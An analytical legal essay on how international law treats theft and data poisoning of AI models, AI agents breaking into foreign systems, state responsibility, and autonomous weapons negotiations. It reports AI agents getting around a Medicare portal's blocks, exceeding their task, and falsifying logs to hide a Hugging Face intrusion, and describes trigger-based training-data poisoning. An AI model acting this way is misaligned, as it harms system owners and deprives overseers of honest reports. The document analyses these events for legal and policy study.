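Suppose a foreign intelligence service logs in to an AI company's servers with a stolen password and copies the weights of its best model. The company's systems keep working normally, and investigators later prove which service did it.

In another case, the service corrupts the company's training data for its next model, a technique called data poisoning. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then does what the service wants. The service might alter files on the company's servers or plant false material on public web pages that the company collects for training.

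| Position | Copying the weights | Corrupting data on the company's servers | Corrupting public web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unclear |
| Certain effects | Probably lawful | Unclear until the model malfunctions | Unclear until the model malfunctions |
| No separate rule | Lawful | Lawful unless the result is coercive | Lawful unless the result is coercive |

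On the strict view, the service violates sovereignty when it logs in. The AU's wording protects the state where the infrastructure is located, so if an American company keeps its model weights in a data centre abroad, the host country has a clearer claim than the United States.

The effects test is hard to satisfy in the case of theft, because nothing stops working and a private AI company doesn't normally perform a governmental function. The victim could argue that it had to take its servers offline to clean them, as the ministry did in Austria's example, but the reply would be that the company's own precaution caused the interruption. Kurosaki mentions a proposal by the scholar Chircop to require only harm that is more than minimal. Under that test, a government that has restricted exports of model weights could argue that it does not consider their loss minor. But the Manual's test is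 about damage and function, and the theft of a valuable secret may affect neither. The answer might change if the service sent an officer into the data centre, since most of the Manual's experts thought that spying by agents physically present in a country violates its sovereignty.

Theft does not fit the British test easily either. Braverman expressly distinguished routine information-gathering from coercion, and a theft that involves no demand or disruption looks more like information-gathering. One could still argue that it is coercive because it deprives a government of control over who may have the model, a matter the government is entitled to decide.

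Poisoning is harder to classify because the harm may come months or years after the act. A supporter of the effects test could argue that a model with a hidden flaw has already lost some of its function, but the victim would struggle to prove this, since the flaw may survive standard safety training or even become better hidden by it. Kurosaki places poisoning outside the British rule because secretly changing training data leaves a government free to choose its policies. That seems right while the flaw is dormant, but if it were later triggered and stopped hospital computers or cut the power, the result would resemble Braverman's examples of unlawful intervention.

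The strict rule also has a gap when attackers corrupt public web pages. Kurosaki cites researchers who showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still listed. This requires no break-in, so the AU's ban on unauthorised access does not clearly cover a foreign state that does it. France's wording might, because it includes any effects that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means.

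### What the victim may do

Whether or not the intrusion was unlawful, the victim state may respond with unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion. It can impose sanctions that break no treaty with the other state, and its prosecutors can charge the hackers under national law. Countermeasures are available only against an unlawful act. A victim of model-weight theft could therefore suspend a duty it owes the thief's state, or disrupt that state's computers in proportion to the injury, on the strict view but not on the British one.

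Countermeasures may not help much after a theft, because their purpose is to make the other state comply with its obligations. The United States says they must stop without undue delay once the wrongful act has ceased, and copying a file may be over before anyone notices. Austria and Japan also accept countermeasures to obtain reparation. Reparation for stolen weights would presumably include deleting every copy, which the victim could hardly verify. Countermeasures could be more useful against poisoning, since the victim might press the other state to reveal which data it corrupted and what the trigger is.

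The AU has reserved its position on countermeasures and on necessity, a point Kurosaki leaves out. African states have therefore agreed on the strictest definition of a violation but not on the main legal remedy for one. Their statement also requires responses to respect territorial sovereignty, so it is doubtful that a victim could lawfully break into the thief's servers to delete the stolen file.

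The plea of necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Unlike countermeasures, the plea does not require a state to prove that another state broke the law first. France and Japan accept that a state may invoke it. It might cover an emergency operation against a server from which someone is about to launch an attack with a stolen model. It would seldom cover a response to a poisoned model, because the victim can usually switch the model off and a hidden flaw may not pose an imminent threat.

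### Kurosaki's argument

Kurosaki argues that governments which protect their freedom to spy leave their own AI assets without legal protection. His reasoning has five steps:

1. A government's position on sovereignty is a trade-off. A stricter rule gives its networks more protection but allows it to do less in other countries' networks.
2. Britain, the United States and their allies now treat AI models, training data and computing infrastructure as national assets.
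3. Theft and data poisoning are the main threats to those assets, and neither causes immediate damage or coerces a government.
4. Under a test of effects or coercion, these operations are therefore not clearly unlawful when they happen, and without a clear breach the victim has no firm basis for countermeasures.
5. A ban on any unauthorised access would make them unlawful from the start.

His most concrete example is a 2023 trial under AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The three countries connected their drones and retrained AI models while the aircraft were flying. If an adversary had stolen or poisoned the training data, Kurosaki says, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty. He thinks Washington can no longer put off deciding whether to adopt the strict rule, though he does not say that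 it should.

The first and fourth steps are sound and do not depend on AI. In 2021, Kenny made much the same point about hacking in general. The fifth step needs an exception for poisoned web pages.

The second step is true, but Kurosaki infers too much from it. He treats several American policies as implicit claims that stealing or poisoning AI assets is wrongful. These include past export controls on weights and the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, whose signatories commit to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". A government can guard a secret without claiming that foreigners who steal it break international law. As Ney observed, most countries punish espionage under their own laws even though, in the American view, international law does not prohibit it. London and Washington seem to have accepted the risk knowingly, so the word "paradox"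 is a little strong, though AI may have increased that risk.

Kurosaki answers that model weights differ from the secrets spies used to steal. In 2015 hackers copied background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, a theft that American officials suspected China of directing. A former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called it "honorable espionage work". Those files held information about people who worked for the government, whereas stolen weights are the capability itself. But Soviet spies obtained American atomic bomb designs in the 1940s, and states did not respond by outlawing espionage. The better argument is that a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model almost immediately, while the Soviet Union needed years and an industry to turn the designs into a weapon.

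Kurosaki also says that sanctions and indictments penalize intruders after the fact and do not protect the asset, but the same is true of countermeasures. His stronger reason for caring whether an intrusion is unlawful is that allies could jointly declare it so, whereas today each acts under its own national law. Even then, they might not be able to respond together, since France holds that only the injured state may take countermeasures. Austria allows other states to take them only when a state breaches a duty owed to the whole international community, which it thinks cyber operations would rarely do.

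### Whether espionage is lawful

No general treaty bans espionage, and states have practised it for centuries. Ney inferred from this that customary international law does not prohibit espionage in itself, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory. Canada and New Zealand take the same view of pure cyber espionage, according to Just Security. But China has written that no state should engage in cyber espionage. Costa Rica accepts that such espionage may breach sovereignty in some circumstances, because the victim often cannot tell whether an intruder has come to collect data or to interfere.

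International law does not ban spying, but even the *Tallinn Manual* accepts that a spy's method may be unlawful, and diplomatic law gives an embassy's computers special protection. If unauthorised access is itself a violation of sovereignty, the aim of gathering information doesn't excuse it. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues on this basis that espionage can violate sovereignty without causing harm, and that the AU's statement makes the contrary view very difficult to maintain. The AU's paragraph on access supports that reading, but the AU says only that surveillance of communications across borders could "potentially" violate territorial sovereignty. Whether spying on an AI company is lawful therefore depends largely on which rule of sovereignty customary law supports.

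### Whether custom is moving towards the strict rule

Kurosaki believes customary law appears to be moving towards the strict view, and that concern about AI may speed this up. He points to the number of states that support that view, but concedes that a majority vote does not make custom and that the practice of states especially affected by a rule also matters.

Most of the states that have stated a position accept sovereignty as a rule, but many of them say an intrusion must cause a certain level of harm to violate it. Just Security counted more than 30 national positions in 2024, a small share of the UN's 193 members. *European Approaches to the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, published by EU Cyber Direct, reports that only 13 of the European Union's 27 members had published one by April 2024. The African Union's position made a serious difference by adding 55 states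 at once, though it encourages members to issue their own statements and says its views may evolve.

State practice is the larger difficulty. Kenny describes three operations that seem to contradict France's own rule. In 2019 French police and a security company altered the Retadup malware on 850,000 infected computers in 140 countries. In 2020 French police extracted messages from more than 60,000 phones using the encrypted service EncroChat in at least 120 countries. In 2021 France joined seven other countries in disrupting the Emotet malware, an operation that reached servers in more than 90 countries. The countries where these devices were located do not appear to have consented. The *Tallinn Manual* might also treat these police operations as violations, because enforcing the law is a governmental function.

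Supporters of the strict rule can reply, as Kurosaki does, that breaking a rule does not abolish it, and that China and Russia deny the intrusions others accuse them of instead of claiming a right to carry them out. This reply works for China and Russia but not for the United States, because Ney publicly defended entering foreign networks to disrupt attacks at their source, a policy called "defend forward", as consistent with international law. Such an open claim of legality could weaken a customary rule or keep one from forming.

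An intrusion nobody knows about is poor evidence of custom, because other states have had no chance to accept it or object. Ney relied instead on many states' silence about countless publicly known intrusions, which he took as evidence that states do not share a belief in a general ban. But silence is ambiguous, since a victim may lack proof, want to protect its sources or be spying on the same country itself. France expressly reserves the right not to name a state it holds responsible, and it maintains that staying quiet does not give up its legal rights. Protests would be better evidence if governments said which rule had been broken, which Britain failed to do in 2018.

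For now, the strict rule seems to be a serious candidate for customary law but not yet established law. According to Kurosaki, the United States has made the matter harder to settle at the UN by opposing a thematic group on international law within the Global Mechanism. Governments that want to protect AI without giving up espionage could try a narrower exception, such as declaring that stealing the weights of certain advanced models violates sovereignty. They would then have to explain why their models deserve more protection than other countries' military plans or medical research.

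### Stolen weights and published weights

If states accepted the strict rule, it would cover one route of AI diffusion, the theft of model weights by another state. It would not cover a criminal gang that steals weights for itself, or an AI agent that breaks in with no state behind it. It is less clear whether the rule would cover distillation. If government agents opened accounts under false names to collect a model's answers in bulk, a lawyer could argue that this was unauthorised access to the provider's servers. The rule would not bind a rival company that did the same on its own initiative.

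Voluntary release does not breach any of the three versions. A company that publishes its weights enters nobody's network, and the people who download them have its permission. The same is true of a state laboratory, even though international law would attribute its release to the state. If an intelligence service steals a model and publishes it, the theft may be unlawful, but people elsewhere do not violate any state's sovereignty by downloading it.

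## Who answers when an AI agent breaks in abroad

The rules on sovereignty bind states, but no government had sent the AI agent that broke into an Australian government website early on 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States). OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was running the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

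### The Medicare breach

Jose and Thomas reported for Reuters that the portal holds national totals on health care use, not individual claims, bank details or medical histories. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept continuing access. But the agent had read internal program files and settings and written a small test file to the server. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent, but the agent had found a way around the blocks.

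OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only after a larger one. In July, nearly 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the American public broadcaster. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. After the July breach, OpenAI searched billions of older runs, and its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August.

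Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told Australia. On 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

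OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

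OpenAI now watches its training runs in real time. This allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The Australian government set up a task force and, at the time of the hearing, was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law.

### When a company's act is a state's act

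Albanese's government complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have to show that the break-in was legally an act of the United States and that it breached an obligation owed to Australia. The first condition fails under each test in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles.

OpenAI is not an organ of the American state. The International Court of Justice has accepted that a private body can be an organ in practice, but only if it depends completely on the state, and selling services to the government does not create that dependence. A company's conduct also counts as the state's when the company exercises governmental authority given to it by law, as when an airline carries out immigration checks. A firm with an official licence to disrupt foreign hackers might meet this test, but research on medical spending does not.

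A state can also be responsible for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that American money, weapons and training for the contra rebels did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of overall control to organised armed groups, but the International Court kept its own test in 2007. Regulating a company or buying its products satisfies neither test. A state can also adopt private conduct as its own, as Iran did when its leaders endorsed the students' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Washington has not done so with the Medicare breach.

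The answer would change if a government had run the agent itself. A state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders, so if an American health agency had given the same agent the same task, the break-in would have been an act of the United States, even though no official wanted it. The United States could hardly plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. The plea fails if the state accepted the risk, and an agency that connects an agent to the internet without the usual safeguards has arguably done so.

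If the agency had instead hired a company to do the research, the United States would probably not be responsible for the break-in. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives a private party lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. A government could therefore reduce its legal exposure by having contractors run its agents. States might want to close that gap before AI agents routinely do government work.

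### An espionage campaign with people in charge

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a case in which people did order the intrusions. Anthropic detected the operation that September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

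How much of the work Claude did does not matter for attribution, because the operators used it as a tool for intrusions they intended. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, but this false story did not change their purpose.

China is responsible if the operators were its intelligence officers, or if they were contractors and it instructed them or had effective control of the operation. Calling them "state-sponsored" does not settle this. The International Court of Justice did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, even though it had funded and trained them. Anthropic did not publish the technical evidence that would let outsiders check the link to the Chinese state, and China says it opposes hacking. Even if the link were proved, the legality of the spying would depend on the disputed rule of sovereignty.

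Anthropic responded much faster than OpenAI. Over about ten days, it mapped the operation, closed accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The cases differ somewhat because Anthropic was watching for misuse by customers, while OpenAI had to search old records for the actions of its own agents. But companies that can monitor their customers can presumably monitor their own experiments too, and OpenAI has since begun to do so.

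### Due diligence

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop harm by private actors. This duty, called due diligence, is based on the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. The court inferred that Albania must have known about them because Albania kept a close watch on the strait.

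Applied to cyber operations, the duty has these elements:

- Knowledge: the government knows that someone is using its territory for an operation that harms another state's rights. Many supporters of the duty think it is enough that the government should have known.
- Capacity: the government has the legal power and the technical means to do something about the operation. A small state with no national response team owes less than the United States does.
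- Reasonable measures: the government does what a reasonable state would do in its position. It does not have to succeed.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* added that the harm must be serious. For private hackers, it also applied the test of whether the operation would have been unlawful if the state had carried it out itself. That test avoids the objection that a private company cannot commit an internationally wrongful act, but it brings back the disagreement over sovereignty.

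France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the African Union accept due diligence as a binding duty in cyberspace. Israel and New Zealand did not accept it in 2020, nor did the United Kingdom in 2021. Israel said that states cooperated voluntarily and did not regard doing so as legally required. New Zealand was not yet convinced that a duty specific to cyberspace had formed. The British government said that UN experts had called the standard on the use of territory a voluntary norm, and that this suggested there was no binding rule. The United States, OpenAI's home state, has not publicly endorsed a binding duty.

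The British inference is weak because a voluntary norm can restate a duty that already binds states. The other two objections also assume that cyberspace needs its own rule, but the duty set out in Corfu Channel applies to territory in general. Still, a government may reasonably ask what that duty requires of it when millions of private computers on its territory send traffic abroad every second.

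Even if the duty is binding, it probably did not make the United States responsible for the Medicare breach. There is no sign that American officials knew about the agent's activity in June, since OpenAI itself did not learn of it until August. The harm was also modest. Australia would struggle to rely on the view in its own 2017 cyber strategy, which concerns a state that is aware of an "internationally wrongful act" from its territory and can end it. Under the law of attribution, OpenAI's agent committed no such act. The duty also depends on territory, so if OpenAI ran the agent in a data centre in a third country, that country would be the first to owe Australia due diligence.

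The later hack in New South Wales raises a harder question for the United States because, by then, the Hugging Face intrusion was public and Albanese had announced the Medicare breach. Australia could argue that Washington should have known that American companies' agents were breaking into other people's systems, and that it was well able to require safeguards. The United States would probably reply that knowing about a general risk is not the same as knowing about a particular operation. International environmental law goes further. In its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, the International Court held that a state must have the likely cross-border effects of a risky industrial project assessed before the project goes ahead. A similar duty to test AI agents before they go online would be sensible, but it is not yet law.

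Australia therefore cannot take countermeasures over the Medicare breach, but it can protest, refuse to buy from OpenAI, or apply its own laws to the company.

### Intent, knowledge and control without an order

Carnegie Europe, a Brussels think tank, argued in *When AI Agents Attack* (July 2026) that rules made for human operators work poorly for AI agents. The Medicare breach shows where this is true.

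Several rules depend on intent. The voluntary norm that protects critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage, and most governments understand coercion, the core element of unlawful intervention, as something a state does on purpose. OpenAI intended to get an answer about medical spending. An agent has no legal personality, so its choice of method does not legally count as anyone's intent unless a person or company shared that intent. The law of state responsibility has no general intent requirement; whether intent matters depends on the specific rule. A government agency's rogue agent could therefore still put the state in breach, at least under a version of the sovereignty rule that depends only on access or effects.

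Knowledge is also a difficult test to apply, because a company can hold complete evidence of its agent's intrusion without anyone having read it. OpenAI's records held evidence of the break-in from the day it happened, but apparently no employee knew about it for almost two months. A human hacker would at least have known. A rule that requires actual knowledge therefore rewards a company for not looking. A standard based on what the company should have known works better, and it becomes stricter with each public incident, so OpenAI had a better excuse in June 2026 than it would have today.

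The legal idea of control comes from cases about armed groups, whose members can disobey. Under the Court's test of effective control, an agent's operator could escape responsibility for every step it had not directed. That would be strange, because a company has more power over its software than any government has over a militia. It can limit what the agent can access, watch what it does and switch it off. It seems better to treat the agent as equipment and attribute its acts to whoever deployed it. Whether the operator was at fault then depends on the care it took, which courts already assess for dangerous machines and animals. The objection is therefore serious for rules that require intent, but much less so for rules that require care.

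### Whether existing law already reaches the company

The reply to Carnegie Europe's argument is that computer-crime and liability law already applies to the company, so national authorities can act without first settling whether a state is responsible. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws that criminalise unauthorised intrusion before writing new ones on AI.

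Under Australia's Criminal Code, it is an offence to intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The law applies to intrusions from abroad when the result occurs in Australia. Companies can also commit the offence, and a court may find that a company had the necessary intent if its culture encouraged or tolerated the conduct.

A prosecutor would still face two problems in the Medicare case. First, the Code treats the physical acts of a company's employees and agents as the company's own, but an "agent" here is almost certainly a person or firm with authority to act, not a program. The prosecutor would therefore have to argue that the employee who started the run caused the access. Second, the prosecutor would have to prove that someone at OpenAI knew the access was unauthorised, and OpenAI says nobody knew about it. A culture of carelessness would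 be easier to show than a culture that tolerated hacking, but carelessness is probably not enough for this offence. The main American computer-crime statute also requires intentional access, so the same difficulty could arise over Hugging Face, where an American company's agents attacked another American company.

A civil claim for negligence does not require intent. Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss. The first two points look arguable, given the missing safeguards. The loss is fairly small, mostly the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, and courts are cautious about awarding damages for purely financial harm. A hospital whose systems an agent had shut down would have a much stronger case.

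Existing law applies to the company, but the most obvious offence requires a state of mind that may not have existed. Legislators could fix this without creating a legal status for AI agents. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company liable when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar law would make a company liable when its AI agent breaks into a computer, unless the company had taken adequate precautions.

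National law also works only if the courts can reach the defendant. OpenAI sent an executive to Sydney because it wants to do business in Australia. A company could ignore an Australian court if it had no customers or assets there and its home state refused to cooperate. The victim would then have to deal with that state's government.

### Notification and the US-China incident channel

If an agent breaks into a foreign ministry's network, the victim may first suspect a deliberate attack by another state. In Australia's case the two governments were allies, and nothing suggests that Canberra suspected Washington. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned in November 2026 that it is unclear how the United States or China would assure the other that an agent's entry into its sensitive infrastructure was not an attack.

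In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council issued almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange would occur "by November 2026" according to the White House and "in November 2026" according to the State Council.

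According to those texts, each side committed to setting up the channel and continuing to talk, but neither promised to report any particular incident. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to Chinese state television, listed similar gaps. The two sides still had to decide how quickly to report, which information to share and what would follow if one side failed to report. They had also not announced who would answer at each end.

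The threshold would determine whether an incident like the Medicare breach would have to be reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. One government would have to tell the other about a break-in at a statistics portal under Triolo's threshold, but not under Chan's.

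A lower threshold would produce more reports and more disputes about secrecy, but it would also give officials practice before a crisis. It seems the better choice, provided routine reports go to technical staff and only grave ones reach leaders.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal in June, and the company had taken as long to tell the US government as it took to tell Australia's, American officials would have had nothing to send through the channel until September.

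The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted within months of Chernobyl, is much more precise. A party must "forthwith" notify the states that an accident may affect when radioactive material could cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. It must also report the accident's time, place and nature. AI incidents are harder to define than radiation leaks, and governments may fear that a report will reveal a secret model or a weakness in their own networks. But the September texts don't include even a provisional definition of an AI incident.

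A warning also has legal consequences. Once a government is told that an operation is coming from its territory, it can no longer claim ignorance under the duty of due diligence. A government that sends a warning about one of its own companies reveals that it knew about the operation, and the victim may ask for how long. That could discourage prompt reports, so it would help if the two countries agreed that a notice is not an admission of responsibility.

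The two governments had already held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes a general call for cooperation against AI safety risks but does not mention the channel or a session of the dialogue.

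Five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the 27th as the date. It is unclear whether the session took place.

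## Autonomous weapons and the requirement of human control

An autonomous weapon poses a deadlier version of the problem in the Medicare break-in, because people give it a general task and it then chooses what to attack. States discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. According to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from the United Nations, the convention's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future agreement on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements are not binding, and when the parties agreed in November to develop an instrument by 2028, they left open whether it would be.

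### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In 2026 the expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed defining a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons, combined with other technology, that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the operator (quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Identifying a target means recognising an object as something to attack, selecting it means settling on that object rather than another, and engaging it means using force against it.

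Just before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, so a manufacturer can't exclude a drone from the definition by describing it as remotely piloted.

He also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. If officers send a drone to search a valley for tanks and the drone picks which ones to hit, it is an autonomous weapon, even though people chose the class. If the officers themselves identified a particular formation of tanks and the weapon attacks that formation, the definition appears to exclude the weapon.

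By this test, the Israeli-made Harpy, which circles over an area and dives at radars it detects, is an autonomous weapon. The guns on many warships that can fire at incoming missiles automatically probably are too. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes drones that keep tracking a target and strike it on their own after losing contact with the pilot. These drones seem to fall outside the definition because the pilot chose the target, but a software update that let them search for targets would bring them inside it.

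A weapon that meets the definition is not for that reason unlawful. The definition only settles which weapons the other elements apply to.

### What human control means

For most of the negotiation, the central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Judgment means a person's decision that an attack is lawful, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Control is the practical ability to keep the attack within that decision, for example by limiting the weapon's targets, area and time of operation, or by calling off the attack. "Context-appropriate" means the amount of control depends on the circumstances. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone looking for vehicles in a town.

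Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and others supported the phrase. Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. Russia considered it subjective and foreign to international law, and the United States said that existing law contained no such requirement. In March 2026 the United States proposed good-faith human judgment and care instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), which many delegations thought too weak.

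In September the group settled on "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The group kept the word "control", and the United States later praised the paragraphs on it as a critical advance.

These paragraphs establish that control matters but do little to establish how much is enough, and governments can still read them very differently. Italy said people may exercise control directly or indirectly, and Russia said each state should choose its own methods. Türkiye said for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

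Late deletions made this worse. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the references that the group removed from the final text after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes: ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability means being able to reconstruct why a weapon struck what it did, which an investigator would need after a mistaken attack. According to in den Bosch, the text still requires that people can understand a system's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a weaker requirement than predictability, but it still has some force.

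### Weapons to ban and weapons to restrict

The elements follow what diplomats call a two-tier approach. States would ban some autonomous weapons outright and put conditions on the rest.

The ban rests on international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. The group's July draft banned autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as that law requires. This mostly restates the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. The conditions on other autonomous weapons include human control, legal reviews and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life.

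The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and helps victims of war, wants two further rules. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed:

- a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people;
- a restriction of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

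The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and the weapon would have to detect this. Some objects, unlike tanks, are military targets only part of the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which becomes a military target while it carries troops. An autonomous weapon launched during that time might hit the bus after it has returned to civilian use.

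Earlier drafts included the restriction to military objects, but the group dropped it and never agreed to the ban on targeting people. Those two rules would have changed the law most. A government can accept the current elements and say, as Türkiye did, that every "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the other parties in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, because humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. The United States has argued this in more detail, saying that better sensors and software could misidentify fewer targets and detect civilians whom a pilot would miss, so a ban adopted now might prohibit weapons that would spare civilians. It would rather clarify how existing rules apply and have states exchange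 information about their practice. India similarly warned against stigmatising a technology that is still changing quickly.

Supporters of new law reply that the existing rules assume that a person knows what they are attacking. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) discusses the duty to verify targets, which requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. When the weapon selects its target after launch, the commander can verify only the type of target and the area, perhaps hours in advance. The final identification depends on software that may fail in conditions its developers never tested.

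They also see a gap in accountability because humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not machines, an argument that in den Bosch summarised for ThePrint. A state is responsible for the weapons its army uses, just as it would be for an AI agent used by one of its agencies. Convicting an individual is harder because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who used an approved weapon in good faith would probably have neither.

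Russia and the United States are right that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons, since it prohibits any weapon whose effects nobody can foresee. But the law does not specify how predictable a weapon must be, and each government decides this for its own weapons, usually in secret. Austria's worry about a "myriad of national approaches" therefore seems justified. The accountability gap is narrower than it sounds, and a new treaty would close it only if it made identifiable commanders responsible for defined precautions. The ICRC's case is strongest on weapons that target people. Supporters of autonomous weapons could answer that human soldiers also kill people who are trying to surrender, but they would need evidence that a machine recognises surrender at least as well as soldiers do.

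### The November conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly during 2026. According to Varella, more than 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft at the start of its March session, and more than 70 were ready by the end of that week. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70).

Before the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia and the United States opposed a binding agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Israel was also opposed, and that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to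 be cancelled. The parties reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

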